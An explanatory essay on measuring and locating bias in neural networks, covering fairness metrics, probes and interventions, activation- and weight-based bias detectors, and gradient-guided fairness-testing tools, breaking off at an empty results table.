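# Finding and fixing bias in neural networks from internal evidence

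## What outputs and internals can each show about bias

A neural network turns an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, into a prediction through many simple calculations, whose settings it learns from training examples. Such a network can be biased in two ways. It may treat people differently, or make more errors about them, depending on their race, sex, age or a similar attribute. It may also rely on a feature that correlated with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers mostly measure bias from a network's outputs, by comparing how often it approves loans or misses disease in different groups. Fewer researchers examine the numbers inside the network, hoping to find where a bias arises and remove it there.

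Outputs and internals can both mislead. A network's predictions can look fair on one set of people and biased on another, and its internals can encode a person's race even when its predictions don't depend on it.

### Layers, activations, directions and probes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the new list on. Each position in that list is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which are the multipliers in the sums, until the network's predictions fit the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

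*A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual image classifier as having two stages. Early layers convert the pixels into a more compact internal description, called the latent space, and the last layers compute the prediction from it. No single pixel marks a person as male or female, so if the prediction depends on sex, it must do so through patterns in the latent space, which may involve several variables.

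Single neurons are often hard to study. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore also work with directions. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations for one input are a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To find a gender direction, researchers commonly subtract the average activations for men from the average for women. The dot product v · h of this direction v and an input's activations h then measures how far the input lies along the direction. This method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction. The assumption has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation.

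A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from activations while the network itself stays untouched. The simplest kind computes

predicted attribute = s(w · h + b)

where the researcher fits w and b on labelled examples and s turns the result into a probability. If the probe identifies the sex of people outside its training set far more often than chance, the activations contain information about sex. The vector w then doubles as a direction.

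### How a shortcut becomes discrimination

*Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) divides demographic bias into unequal decisions, such as those of a recruiting tool that favours men, and unequal prediction quality. Its example of unequal quality is an evaluation of three systems that classify the gender of faces, where error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Training usually minimises overall error, so a network that cannot fit everyone will fit the majority.

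Dataset bias need not involve people. In a well-known case that Risser and colleagues retell, a network distinguished wolves from huskies with reasonable accuracy by relying on the snow in the background. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and this one fails when a wolf is photographed on grass.

A shortcut causes bias when it is a word or trait associated with a group of people. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that rates internet comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Words such as "gay" occurred relatively often in the comments that human raters had marked as toxic, so the model learned to treat them as signs of toxicity. The skewed dataset therefore put anyone who mentioned being gay at a disadvantage.

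Social inequality also affects the data. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, even if residents break the law no more than anyone else. Neighbourhood then predicts the arrest label well, mainly because of differences in policing rather than crime.

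### Measuring bias from outputs

Let G stand for a person's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the network's decision, with 1 as the favourable value. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender, and its network approves 300 from group 0 and 240 from group 1. The approval rates are 30% and 24%, so the gap is 6 percentage points and the ratio is 0.8. That ratio is exactly the usual cut-off, which corresponds to an "80% rule" in the legal literature. Approval rates of 90% and 84% would give the same gap but a ratio of 0.93.

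These figures leave out whether the applicants would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which brings repayment in:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Both groups must have the same chance of approval among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. (Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires this only among people who would repay.) Suppose the lender's applicants divide as follows.

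| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 280 |
| Approved among them | 240 | 168 |
| Would default | 600 | 720 |
| Approved among them | 60 | 72 |
| All approvals | 300 | 240 |

In both groups the network approves 60% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, so equalized odds holds exactly. The approval gap comes entirely from the different repayment rates: (0.60 − 0.10) × (0.40 − 0.28) = 0.06. When repayment rates differ, equalized odds and parity (equal approval rates) can both hold only if the network approves good and bad risks equally often, which makes it useless for telling them apart. Imposing parity also lowers accuracy. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses the known result that, under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their repayment rates,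 which is 12 percentage points here.

Equalized odds depends on labels that may be missing or biased. A lender rarely learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. When the label is an arrest record, equalizing error rates doesn't remove the unfairness in who gets arrested.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network serves worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum over groups g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

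The lender's network is right about 780 people in group 0 and 816 in group 1, so its worst-group accuracy is 78%. Group 0 has the lower accuracy even though it gets more approvals. Researchers who study shortcuts usually define groups by label and shortcut together, because the shortcut fails in groups such as wolves without snow. If the lender's groups are also split by repayment, worst-group accuracy drops to 60%, which is the accuracy for creditworthy applicants in either group.

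All of these measures compare groups. Counterfactual fairness concerns one person, and asks whether the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues write it as

P(Ŷ(G←g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

where X holds the person's other recorded features and the arrow means that group membership changes along with everything it causes. Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership shapes a person's life, which few auditors have. The practical substitute is a test on paired inputs, two inputs x and x′ that are alike except for a demographic signal such as a name. Garg and colleagues call a model f fair on such pairs if

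|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε, and they report the average difference as a gap. Some pairs ought to differ. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity model that scores them alike is making a mistake.

A model that passes group measures of bias can still treat individuals unfairly. Garg and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy equalized odds while failing on counterfactual sentence pairs, or the reverse, because the pairs include sentences that never occur in the data. Similarly, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) points out that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the same data and under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

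### Two terms that cancel

Suppose another lender's model scores applicants as

score = x − 2g + 2p

where x measures ability to repay, g is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and p is a proxy, say 1 for people who live in a certain district. In the test data everyone in group 1 lives in the district and nobody else does. So p always equals g, the two terms cancel, and the score is simply x. If x spreads evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups and the lender approves scores of 7 or more, 30% of each group gets a loan. Demographic parity holds perfectly.

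Then half of group 1 moves out of the district. The people who moved now score x − 2, so they need an x of at least 9 to be approved, and only 10% of them have that. Group 1's approval rate falls to 20% while group 0's stays at 30%, although the model is the same and nobody's ability to repay has changed. In general, group 1's average score minus group 0's is −2 + 2(q₁ − q₀), where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of each group living in the district. When those shares are equal, group 1's average is lower by the full 2-point penalty.

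An auditor who read the weights would have seen the −2 on g before anyone moved. Output tests can also catch it, either on the new population or on the old applicants with only g flipped. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey of fairness research, describes an "Unfairness Score", the share of people whose predicted label would change under such a flip. This model's Unfairness Score is 20% on the same data where the approval gap is zero. Comparing groups doesn't reveal the bias when g and p are always equal in the data. Training on such data doesn't prevent the bias either, since x, x − 2g + 2p and x − 50g + 50p all fit it equally well.

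*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a retailer that predicts pregnancy from purchases and advertises baby products to the customers it predicts are pregnant. To hide the pattern, it sends the same adverts to customers who are not pregnant and seldom look at adverts. Pregnancy and advertising then no longer correlate, which would also be true of a retailer that chose its audience by purchases unrelated to pregnancy. To tell the two retailers apart, Datta and colleagues search the program for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. They call this proxy use.

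A deep network has no term labelled g, so an auditor has to find the relevant direction first. Recent studies of language models report mismatches between outputs and internals. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found equal mortgage approvals but also race-linked activations that changed decisions when amplified. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a benchmark of recommender systems, reports mismatches in both directions, including recommendations that differ while the activations stay similar. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) concludes that output measures of fairness are necessary but may not be sufficient.

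### Encoded, used, unfair

Evidence from inside a network has to show whether the attribute is encoded, whether it is used, and whether its use causes unfair treatment. The attribute is encoded if someone can read it from the activations, and it is used if changing it there changes the decision.

Encoding is the easiest claim to establish, but it is also the easiest to overinterpret. A lending model could compute group membership, g, in one neuron and then multiply that neuron's output by zero, so that the score is x. A probe would recover g perfectly, yet deleting the neuron would change no decision. The probe does equally well on the cancelling model, and the test outputs are identical, but deleting g there raises the score of every member of group 1 by 2 points. Only an intervention or new data can distinguish the two models.

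Information about a group can also be present because it is part of the task. Parikh and colleagues argue that if a disease is more common in one group, activations that encode only the disease still carry information about the group. In the first lender's table, someone who knew only whether each applicant would repay could guess the applicant's group correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

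A complex probe may infer the attribute from features that the network ignores. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, discusses this risk. The standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain the result.

To test use, researchers intervene. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction,

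h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the remaining layers run. Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead, h′ = h + αv. If decisions shift, the network was using something along that direction. If they do not, Barez and colleagues caution, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and imperfect removal can also damage other concepts.

The cancelling model, with x, g and p as its three activations, shows how a null result can arise. In the test data the two groups differ equally in g and p, so the difference between their averages is the direction (0, 1, 1). Steering along it adds −2α and +2α to the score, which sum to zero, and ablating it leaves every score at x. Both interventions therefore fail to detect the model's 2-point penalty for group membership. With the data from after the move, the direction becomes (0, 1, 0.5) and the effect appears, so internal tests depend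 on the data used much as output tests do.

Proof that a network uses group membership does not settle whether it is unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer whose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest version, preference for red cars is c = u + g, where u is aggression, g is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and accidents depend only on u. The best prediction is then c − g, which equals u. The weight of −1 on g looks like discrimination, but it removes the part of the color preference unrelated to driving. If the insurer drops g to be fair, it will charge members of the group more for the same risk.

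The −2 in the lending model could be a correction of the same kind. If belonging to group 1 always causes people to live in the district, the model is counterfactually fair by Kusner and colleagues' definition, even though a paired test that flips only g finds a 2-point difference. Whether the −2 is such a correction depends on how people come to live where they do, which can't be determined from the weights.

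Outputs cannot settle whether a model is biased either, as Hardt and colleagues proved by constructing two scenarios. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership as well as a legitimate feature. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income that directly determines repayment. The joint statistics of scores, outcomes and groups are identical in both scenarios, so any test based on them must give the same result in both. Access to the features barely helps unless someone knows what they mean. Datta and colleagues therefore leave the last step to human judgement, since a lender's use of income may be acceptable even where income is a proxy for a protected attribute.

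Erasing the attribute without making that judgement can do harm. Parikh and colleagues trained models whose internal representations had nearly the same distribution in every group. They tested this on several datasets, including Dutch, a tabular benchmark from which they had removed half the positive examples in the group with fewer of them. On Dutch, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy where chance is 0.5, fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Equalized odds also worsened on three of the other four tabular datasets. It improved on the fourth and on two chest X-ray tasks, though a probe could still partly recover the group on the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with such methods likewise came from incomplete removal. When they matched the groups only among people with the same outcome,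 the Dutch equalized-odds gap was 0.03 and AUROC stayed at 0.89. The parity achieved by full erasure also depends on the population. In models trained on data with equal outcome rates, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 once those rates diverged.

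## Detectors tested on networks trained with a known bias

A bias detector is hard to check on a real system because nobody knows for certain how biased the system is or why. Researchers therefore create the bias themselves. They train some networks on data dominated by one group and others on balanced data, then test whether a measurement of activations or weights separates the two kinds of network. They know which data each network was trained on, so they can check the detector's result for every network. If the networks are otherwise alike, researchers can also attribute an internal difference to the training data.

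In these tests, the right answer depends only on the training data. A network trained mostly on one group counts as biased even if it is almost as accurate on the other groups, so researchers still have to measure its accuracy on each group.

### Measuring how strongly a layer responds

*InsideBias* (Serna, Peña and colleagues, 2020) studies convolutional networks that classify faces by gender. Each layer of such a network slides many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern.

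The InsideBias method reduces a whole layer to one number per group. It first averages each feature map over its n₁ × n₂ positions:

Āᵢ = (1 / (n₁n₂)) Σ Aᵢ(x, y)

It then keeps only the largest of these averages,

λ = maxᵢ Āᵢ

so a layer whose feature maps average 2, 0.5 and 3 has λ = 3. After averaging λ over the images of each group, the method divides the lowest group's value by the highest:

Λ = (lowest group's λ) / (highest group's λ)

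This activation ratio is 1 if the layer responds equally strongly to every group. Serna and colleagues classify a network as biased if the ratio falls below a chosen threshold. They recommend measuring the ratio in a late layer, where filters respond to features closely related to the task. If the network learned those features mainly from one group, the features may match faces from other groups less well.

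The faces came from DiveFace, a collection of 72,000 photographs of 24,000 people, with equal numbers of men and women from three broad groups. People in Group A have ancestry in East Asia, those in Group B in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, and those in Group C in Europe. Serna and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are crude.

They used two architectures, a VGG (a plain stack of convolutional layers) and a ResNet (which adds connections that skip layers). For each architecture, they trained three biased networks and one balanced network, each on 18,000 images. The biased networks' training data had 16,200 images (90%) from one group and 900 (5%) from each of the other two, while the balanced networks' had 6,000 from each group. The accuracies below come from 18,000 images of people who were not in the training data, and the activation ratios come from 15 images.

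| Network | Main training group | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | A | 95.72% | 94.16% | 94.68% | 0.83 |
| VGG | B | 94.16% | 95.82% | 94.06% | 0.69 |
| VGG | C | 92.46% | 94.63% | 96.71% | 0.82 |
| VGG | Balanced | 94.84% | 95.69% | 95.28% | 0.93 |
| ResNet | A | 96.84% | 94.14% | 94.45% | 0.90 |
| ResNet | B | 93.29% | 96.86% | 95.40% | 0.85 |
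| ResNet | C | 94.80% | 95.21% | 97.01% | 0.90 |
| ResNet | Balanced | 95.50% | 95.35% | 96.11% | 0.99 |

Every biased network was most accurate on its main training group. The accuracy gap between its best and worst groups ranged from 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with less than 0.9 points for the balanced networks. Accuracy averaged over the groups would not have revealed the imbalance. The ResNet trained mostly on Group C averaged 95.67%, and the balanced ResNet 95.65%.

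One accuracy in the table is probably a misprint. For the VGG trained mostly on Group B, Serna and colleagues give an average of 94.16% and a standard deviation of 1.31 points, but the three group accuracies average 94.68%. An accuracy of about 92.6% on Group A would fit both the published average and the standard deviation. The gap between groups for that network is 1.8 points using the printed accuracies, or 3.2 points if Group A's is corrected to 92.6%.

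These gaps are modest because even a few training images from the other groups raise accuracy considerably. In a more extreme version of the experiment, Serna and colleagues trained networks on 18,000 images from a single group. A plain convolutional network trained only on Group C classified 78.6% of Group A images correctly, while the VGG trained with an additional 900 Group A images reached 92.5%.

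### What 15 images can show

The 15 photographs, five from each group, have similar poses, lighting and quality. Every network gave the correct gender a confidence of at least 99.9% on average in each group, so its outputs on these images showed no sign of bias. The activations did differ. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG trained mostly on Group B, λ was 2.24 for Group A, 3.25 for Group B and 2.61 for Group C, which gives

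Λ = 2.24 / 3.25 = 0.69

In at least five of the six biased networks, the group that had supplied most of the training data had the highest activation. Training imbalance evidently affects activations, because the leading group changed between networks while the photographs stayed the same.

It is less clear that the ratio works as a detector. The biased networks scored between 0.69 and 0.90, and the balanced ones scored 0.93 and 0.99, so a threshold sorts all eight correctly only if it lies between 0.90 and 0.93. Someone who already knows which networks are biased can easily choose such a threshold, but an auditor with one unfamiliar network would first need reference networks, both biased and balanced, to learn what ratios to expect.

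Those reference networks would have to resemble the audited one closely, because the scale of activations is partly arbitrary. In a plain convolutional network with the usual activation function, multiplying a filter's activations by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 changes no predictions. Suppose a layer's two filters have average activations of 3 and 1 for one group and 2 and 1 for another. The groups' values of λ are 3 and 2, so the ratio is 0.67. Rescaling the second filter this way raises λ to 10 for both groups and the ratio to 1, even though the network's predictions stay the same.

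Five images per group also give no estimate of error. For illustration, if λ varied from image to image with a standard deviation of 10%, an average over five images would have a standard error of about 4.5%. The highest and lowest of three such averages would typically differ by about 1.7 standard errors, or 7.6%, even if the network responded equally to all groups. The ratio would then be about 0.93, the same as the balanced VGG's score. Because the ratio compares the two extremes, chance differences can only pull it below 1.

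The ratio does not measure how serious a bias is, either. The VGG trained mostly on Group A and the one trained mostly on Group C have nearly identical ratios, 0.83 and 0.82, but their accuracy gaps are 1.6 and 4.3 points. The ratio can also miss an affected group. In the VGG trained mostly on Group A, λ was 2.90 for Group A and 2.89 for Group B, yet the network was 1.6 points less accurate on Group B. Its ratio was low only because Group C had a λ of 2.41.

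Still, an output test needs many more images. To detect a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of images needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 96% and 94%, n is about 1,860. The required number falls quickly as the gap grows. About 440 images per group would be enough for the 4.3-point gap of the VGG trained mostly on Group C, and about 70 for the network trained only on that group.

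An output test on 15 images is nearly useless, because a network with 94% accuracy has a 73% chance of getting any five images right. Activations may well carry more information per image than a count of errors. But the 15-image test has no known error rates, unlike the figure of 1,860. Serna and colleagues present activations as evidence to use alongside performance, most useful when test images are scarce.

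A later study by some of the same researchers tested InsideBias on 6,000 networks, using 60 images, 20 from each group. Each network had trained on DiveFace faces from only one group, so the bias was stronger than in the 90/5/5 experiment. InsideBias detected 86% of the networks biased towards Black faces, but only 23% of those biased towards Asian faces and 3% of those biased towards Caucasian faces. The three kinds were equally common, so it detected 37% overall. These uneven results suggest that the activation levels it measures depend heavily on the faces themselves as well as on the training mix. The test included no balanced networks, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate.

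### Reading bias from weights alone

That larger study is *IFBiD* (Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about a detector that needs no test images. Test images can be misleading. In the paper's example, a gender classifier gives a white man a score of 0.99 and a Black man 0.87. The difference came from glasses, and the classifier scores another photograph of a Black man at 0.99, but the ratio of 0.88 between the first two scores looks like ethnic bias. Activations would be open to the same mistake, since they also depend on the images.

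IFBiD (Inference-Free Bias Detection) is a neural network whose training examples are other neural networks. It takes all of a network's weights as input and predicts which kind of biased data that network was trained on.

Two networks trained on the same data usually end up with different weights, because training starts from random values. A filter that responds to a certain color might be third in one network's layer and twentieth in another's. The detector has to recognize a pattern wherever it occurs in the weights, so it uses convolutions, as image classifiers do to recognize an object anywhere in a photograph. It processes each layer's weights in a separate module and combines the results to classify the network.

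Serna and colleagues first tried this on colored MNIST, a version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit from 0 to 9 has its own average color, and each training image gets a color drawn at random around that average. When the variance is smaller, color predicts the digit more reliably, which makes the shortcut stronger. They trained 48,000 small networks at four levels of variance, then used 40,000 to train the detector and 8,000 to test it. The two sets of networks learned from different images.

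Every network was more than 99% accurate on its own training images. On digits with random colors, average per-digit accuracy depended on how strong the shortcut had been.

| Strength of the color shortcut | Variance of the color | Accuracy on randomly colored digits |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.05 | 84% |
| Low | 0.04 | 75% |
| High | 0.03 | 61% |
| Very high | 0.02 | 45% |

The detector distinguished networks with the strongest shortcut from those with the weakest with more than 99% accuracy, and it needed only about 100 example networks to reach roughly 90%. Assigning networks to all four levels of shortcut strength was harder. The best detector reached 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Weights therefore contain information about how much a network relies on color. But even the networks with a "very low" shortcut lost about 15 points when the colors were random, so the experiment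 did not test whether a detector can tell a mildly biased network from an unbiased one.

An output test would also have worked here. About 20 randomly colored digits per network are enough to tell 84% accuracy from 45%, by the sample-size formula above. A tester must suspect that color is the shortcut to prepare these digits, but training the example networks for IFBiD requires the same suspicion.

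The second experiment used 36,000 gender classifiers, each trained on 12,000 DiveFace images from one ethnic group. They were about 89% accurate on the group they were trained on and between 80% and 83% on the others. From the weights alone, the detector identified the favoured group correctly 83% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It identified 95% of the networks biased towards Asian faces and 79% of each of the other two kinds. A standard classifier trained on the same weights as a single list of 97,000 numbers identified 71%, 30% and 26% respectively, so the detector's ability to find a filter in any position matters.

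This result is much better than InsideBias's on the same networks. However, all 36,000 networks were biased, and the detector could only output "Asian", "Black" or "Caucasian", so it would have given a balanced network one of these labels too.

IFBiD also works only on networks with exactly the same architecture as its training examples. Training 30,000 gender classifiers as examples was feasible because each had only about 100,000 parameters, but it would not be feasible for networks with billions. Anyone who can train such examples already has thousands of labelled faces from every group. An auditor with about 300 faces from each of two groups could detect the gap between 89.5% accuracy on Asian faces and 81.5% on Black faces directly from the classifier's outputs.

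Glasses can also confound a detector that uses no test images. If people in one group wear glasses more often in the training photographs, the example networks may differ because of the glasses, and the detector may learn to recognise that difference. Serna and colleagues warn that hidden confounders can affect the training of the example networks.

### Milder imbalances and balanced networks

In *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026) extended both methods and added another. They trained and evaluated more than 127,000 networks on DiveFace and coloured MNIST, varying how unbalanced the training data was.

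ActivationBias, the successor to InsideBias, replaces the fixed threshold with a Mann–Whitney U test. The test pairs every image in one group with every image in the other and counts how often the first group's image has the higher activation. If the groups don't differ, that should happen in about half of the pairs. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least as far from half, which is the error estimate InsideBias lacked. With five images per group, the same group must have the higher activation in at least 23 of the 25 pairs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

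SpaceBias, the new method, uses the activations just before the final classification layer. It describes each group by a distribution of neighbour probabilities, which reflect how the group's inputs lie relative to one another in that space. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares two groups by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of each group with values of t or less. There is some reason for caution about evidence of this kind. The *IFBiD* paper cites an earlier study by Glüge and colleagues, who clustered the internal representations of face-recognition networks and found no correlation between how well the groups separated and how biased the network was. SpaceBias uses a different measure, so that result does not rule it out.

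Both tests can show that two groups' internal values differ, but not why. With enough images, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, and it may come from lighting or age rather than from the training mix. WeightBias, the third method, extends IFBiD and still relies on a second network trained on the weights of many other networks. None of these methods is meant to find the neurons responsible, which a separate line of research in software testing aims to do.

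The most informative result is that as the training data approached balance, the internal differences between groups shrank smoothly and detection became less reliable. This gradual change strengthens the case that imbalance causes the differences, but it also means that the detectors are weakest on mild imbalances.

The benchmark site Wizwand lists some of Serna and colleagues' results for colored MNIST but does not name the method that produced them. In these experiments, the severity of the bias is the share of each of three colors in the training data, and red is the most common.

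| Training shares | Result |
|---|---|
| 99 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 100% of biased networks detected |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 100% detected |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 100% detected |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 86% detected |
| Balanced | 95% correctly classified as unbiased |

The last row covers balanced networks, which the *IFBiD* experiments did not include. The importance of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how common bias is. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 networks, of which 100 were trained on data with a 60/20/20 imbalance and 900 on balanced data. The detector would flag 86 of the biased networks and 45 of the balanced ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false. There is no reason to expect error rates this low on face photographs, where people differ in much more than color.

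### Biases that nobody planted

Risser and colleagues distinguish testing a network for a suspected bias from discovering biases that nobody suspected. All of these experiments test for suspected biases. InsideBias and ActivationBias need test images sorted into groups, and IFBiD needs example networks with each bias it is supposed to recognise. The experiments don't show whether these detectors would reveal that a gender classifier fails on people with beards if nobody had labelled beards.

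Researchers have also looked for group differences in networks without planting any. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) applied probes and activation maps to existing image networks. In a late layer of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, activations varied most with a person's age. They also differed between racial groups, but not consistently across ages and genders. These results are hard to interpret because no bias was planted, so there is no known answer to check them against. Old and young faces look different, so a network may well respond differently to them even if its training data was perfectly balanced.

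*Latent Feature Alignment* (2025) uses no attribute labels. It groups faces whose representations in a face-recognition network lie along the same direction, and people then examine what the faces in each group have in common, such as age, ethnicity or clothing. On two datasets and four recognition models, its groups were more coherent than those from two standard methods, k-means clustering and nearest-neighbour search. Coherent groups are easier to interpret, but an auditor still has to compare error rates to find out whether the network is less accurate for a group.

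The face experiments also leave biased labels untested, because they create bias by changing how many images each group supplies. Suppose a training set has 6,000 faces from each group, but annotators have recorded 10% of the women in one group as men. InsideBias looks for weak responses to a group, but there is no particular reason to expect weaker responses to any group here because all are equally represented. An IFBiD detector might learn to recognise the problem from example networks trained on such labels, but its published examples include none. An output test would also miss the bias if its labels came from the same annotators, because it would count the network's copied mistakes as correct. Internal evidence would be especially valuable in that case, but a detector's success with unequal group sizes is no evidence that it would help with biased labels.

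## Software tests that trace unfair decisions to neurons

None of the detectors in those experiments identifies the neurons behind a biased decision. Between 2020 and 2023, software engineers built several tools that come closer, treating an unfair decision as a bug. The simpler tools only searched for inputs that trigger it, while the more ambitious ones also traced it to particular neurons and patched the network. Most of the networks were tiny. A typical one had 13 input features, layers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, and about 3,600 weights.

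### Individual discrimination

The bug that most of these tools look for is individual discrimination. A network D discriminates at an input x if another input x′ differs from x only in protected attributes, such as sex or race, and

D(x) ≠ D(x′)

This is a strict paired-input test because the decision has to change, not just the score. The inputs don't have to describe real people, so a search can try any combination of permitted values for age, occupation and other attributes. It counts every combination for which changing the protected attribute changes the decision.

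A lender could pass this test by deleting the column for sex, because the tester would then have no value to change. The network might still penalise women through a proxy. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* and add that gender in a photograph is hard to change.

The earliest tools were black-box, meaning they used only the network's outputs. Themis tries random inputs. Aequitas also starts at random, but then makes small changes to each unfair case it finds. Symbolic Generation imitates the network near an input with a decision tree, then uses a solver to construct inputs that take other branches.

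### Following the gradient

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), which guides the search with a gradient computed from the network's weights. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each input feature on the network's loss, the error that training minimises. Two versions of a person get different decisions only if the network's decision boundary runs between them, so ADF moves both versions in the same steps until the boundary separates them.

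The extended paper, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), works through an example from Census Income, a dataset that later papers call Adult. It has 32,561 training records with 13 features, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. ADF starts with a man who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is missing. The network makes the same decision when his sex is changed to female. ADF computes the gradient for both versions and picks the features where the two gradients have the same sign, because changing those pushes both versions towards the decision boundary. It raises the working hours to 41, shifts three other coded features by one and lowers the country code from 100, which means missing, to 99. Because 99 is invalid, ADF replaces it with 39, the last country on the list. The network then makes different decisions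 for the man and the woman.

A local search then looks for more cases nearby. It mostly changes features with small gradients, so the two versions are likely to stay on opposite sides of the boundary. In the example, it lowers the working hours from 41 back to 40 and finds a second case. Both cases count, even though they differ by only one hour of work a week.

The totals are large partly because Zhang and colleagues started from up to 1,000 records and tried 1,000 variations of each case they found. For gender on the Census data, ADF found 47,644 cases and Aequitas found 2,930. ADF also tried far more distinct inputs, and 18% of them were discriminatory, compared with 9% for Aequitas. Over six combinations of dataset and attribute, ADF found on average 25 times as many cases as Aequitas. ADF's advantage over Symbolic Generation was speed. It found 4,164 cases in 500 seconds, while Symbolic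 Generation found 280, but the share of inputs that were discriminatory was about the same, at 18% for ADF and 19% for Symbolic Generation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers of toxic comments, where ADF replaces words with similar ones. In one comment about racist terms, it replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", chosen from ten candidates that also included "Nazis" and "Germans". This changed the comment's meaning, but the test only requires that the two versions of the new comment that it compares differ only in the protected word.

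*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) introduced EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases and speeds them up. EIDIG uses the gradient of the output instead of the loss, which takes less computation. In the global search, it adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones and the search is less likely to get stuck. In the local search, it recomputes gradients less often.

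ADF and EIDIG use gradients, which require access to the weights, to find unfair outputs sooner. They don't show where in the network a bias arises. *MAFT* (2024) replaces EIDIG's gradient with an estimate, so it runs the same kind of search without access to the network's internals.

### NeuronFair and its "biased neurons"

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, use activations as well. For each neuron k they flip the protected attribute in N records and average the change in activation:

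z_k = (1/N) Σ |f_k(xᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ′)|

They squeeze these values into the range from 0 to 1 with the tanh function, then plot the share of a layer's neurons above each possible threshold. The area under this curve equals the average of the squeezed values, and the layer with the largest area counts as the most biased. Neurons in that layer with values above a cut-off are called "biased neurons", and the search then favours inputs that make them react more strongly.

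In the Adult network, 24 of the 32 neurons in the second layer qualified as biased for gender, so the label is broad. The ranking of layers also depends on the arbitrary scale of activations, as InsideBias's ratio did. A large reaction to gender shows only that a neuron encodes gender, not that the network uses it in its decisions. Zheng and colleagues say that setting such neurons to zero reduced discrimination, which would be evidence of use, but they give no figures.

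The discriminatory cases NeuronFair generated reportedly activated all 24 biased neurons, compared with 18 for EIDIG's cases and 15 for ADF's. This is weak support, since NeuronFair searches for inputs that affect those neurons.

The main result is the number of cases. On the Adult data, Zheng and colleagues found:

| Protected attribute | Aequitas | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
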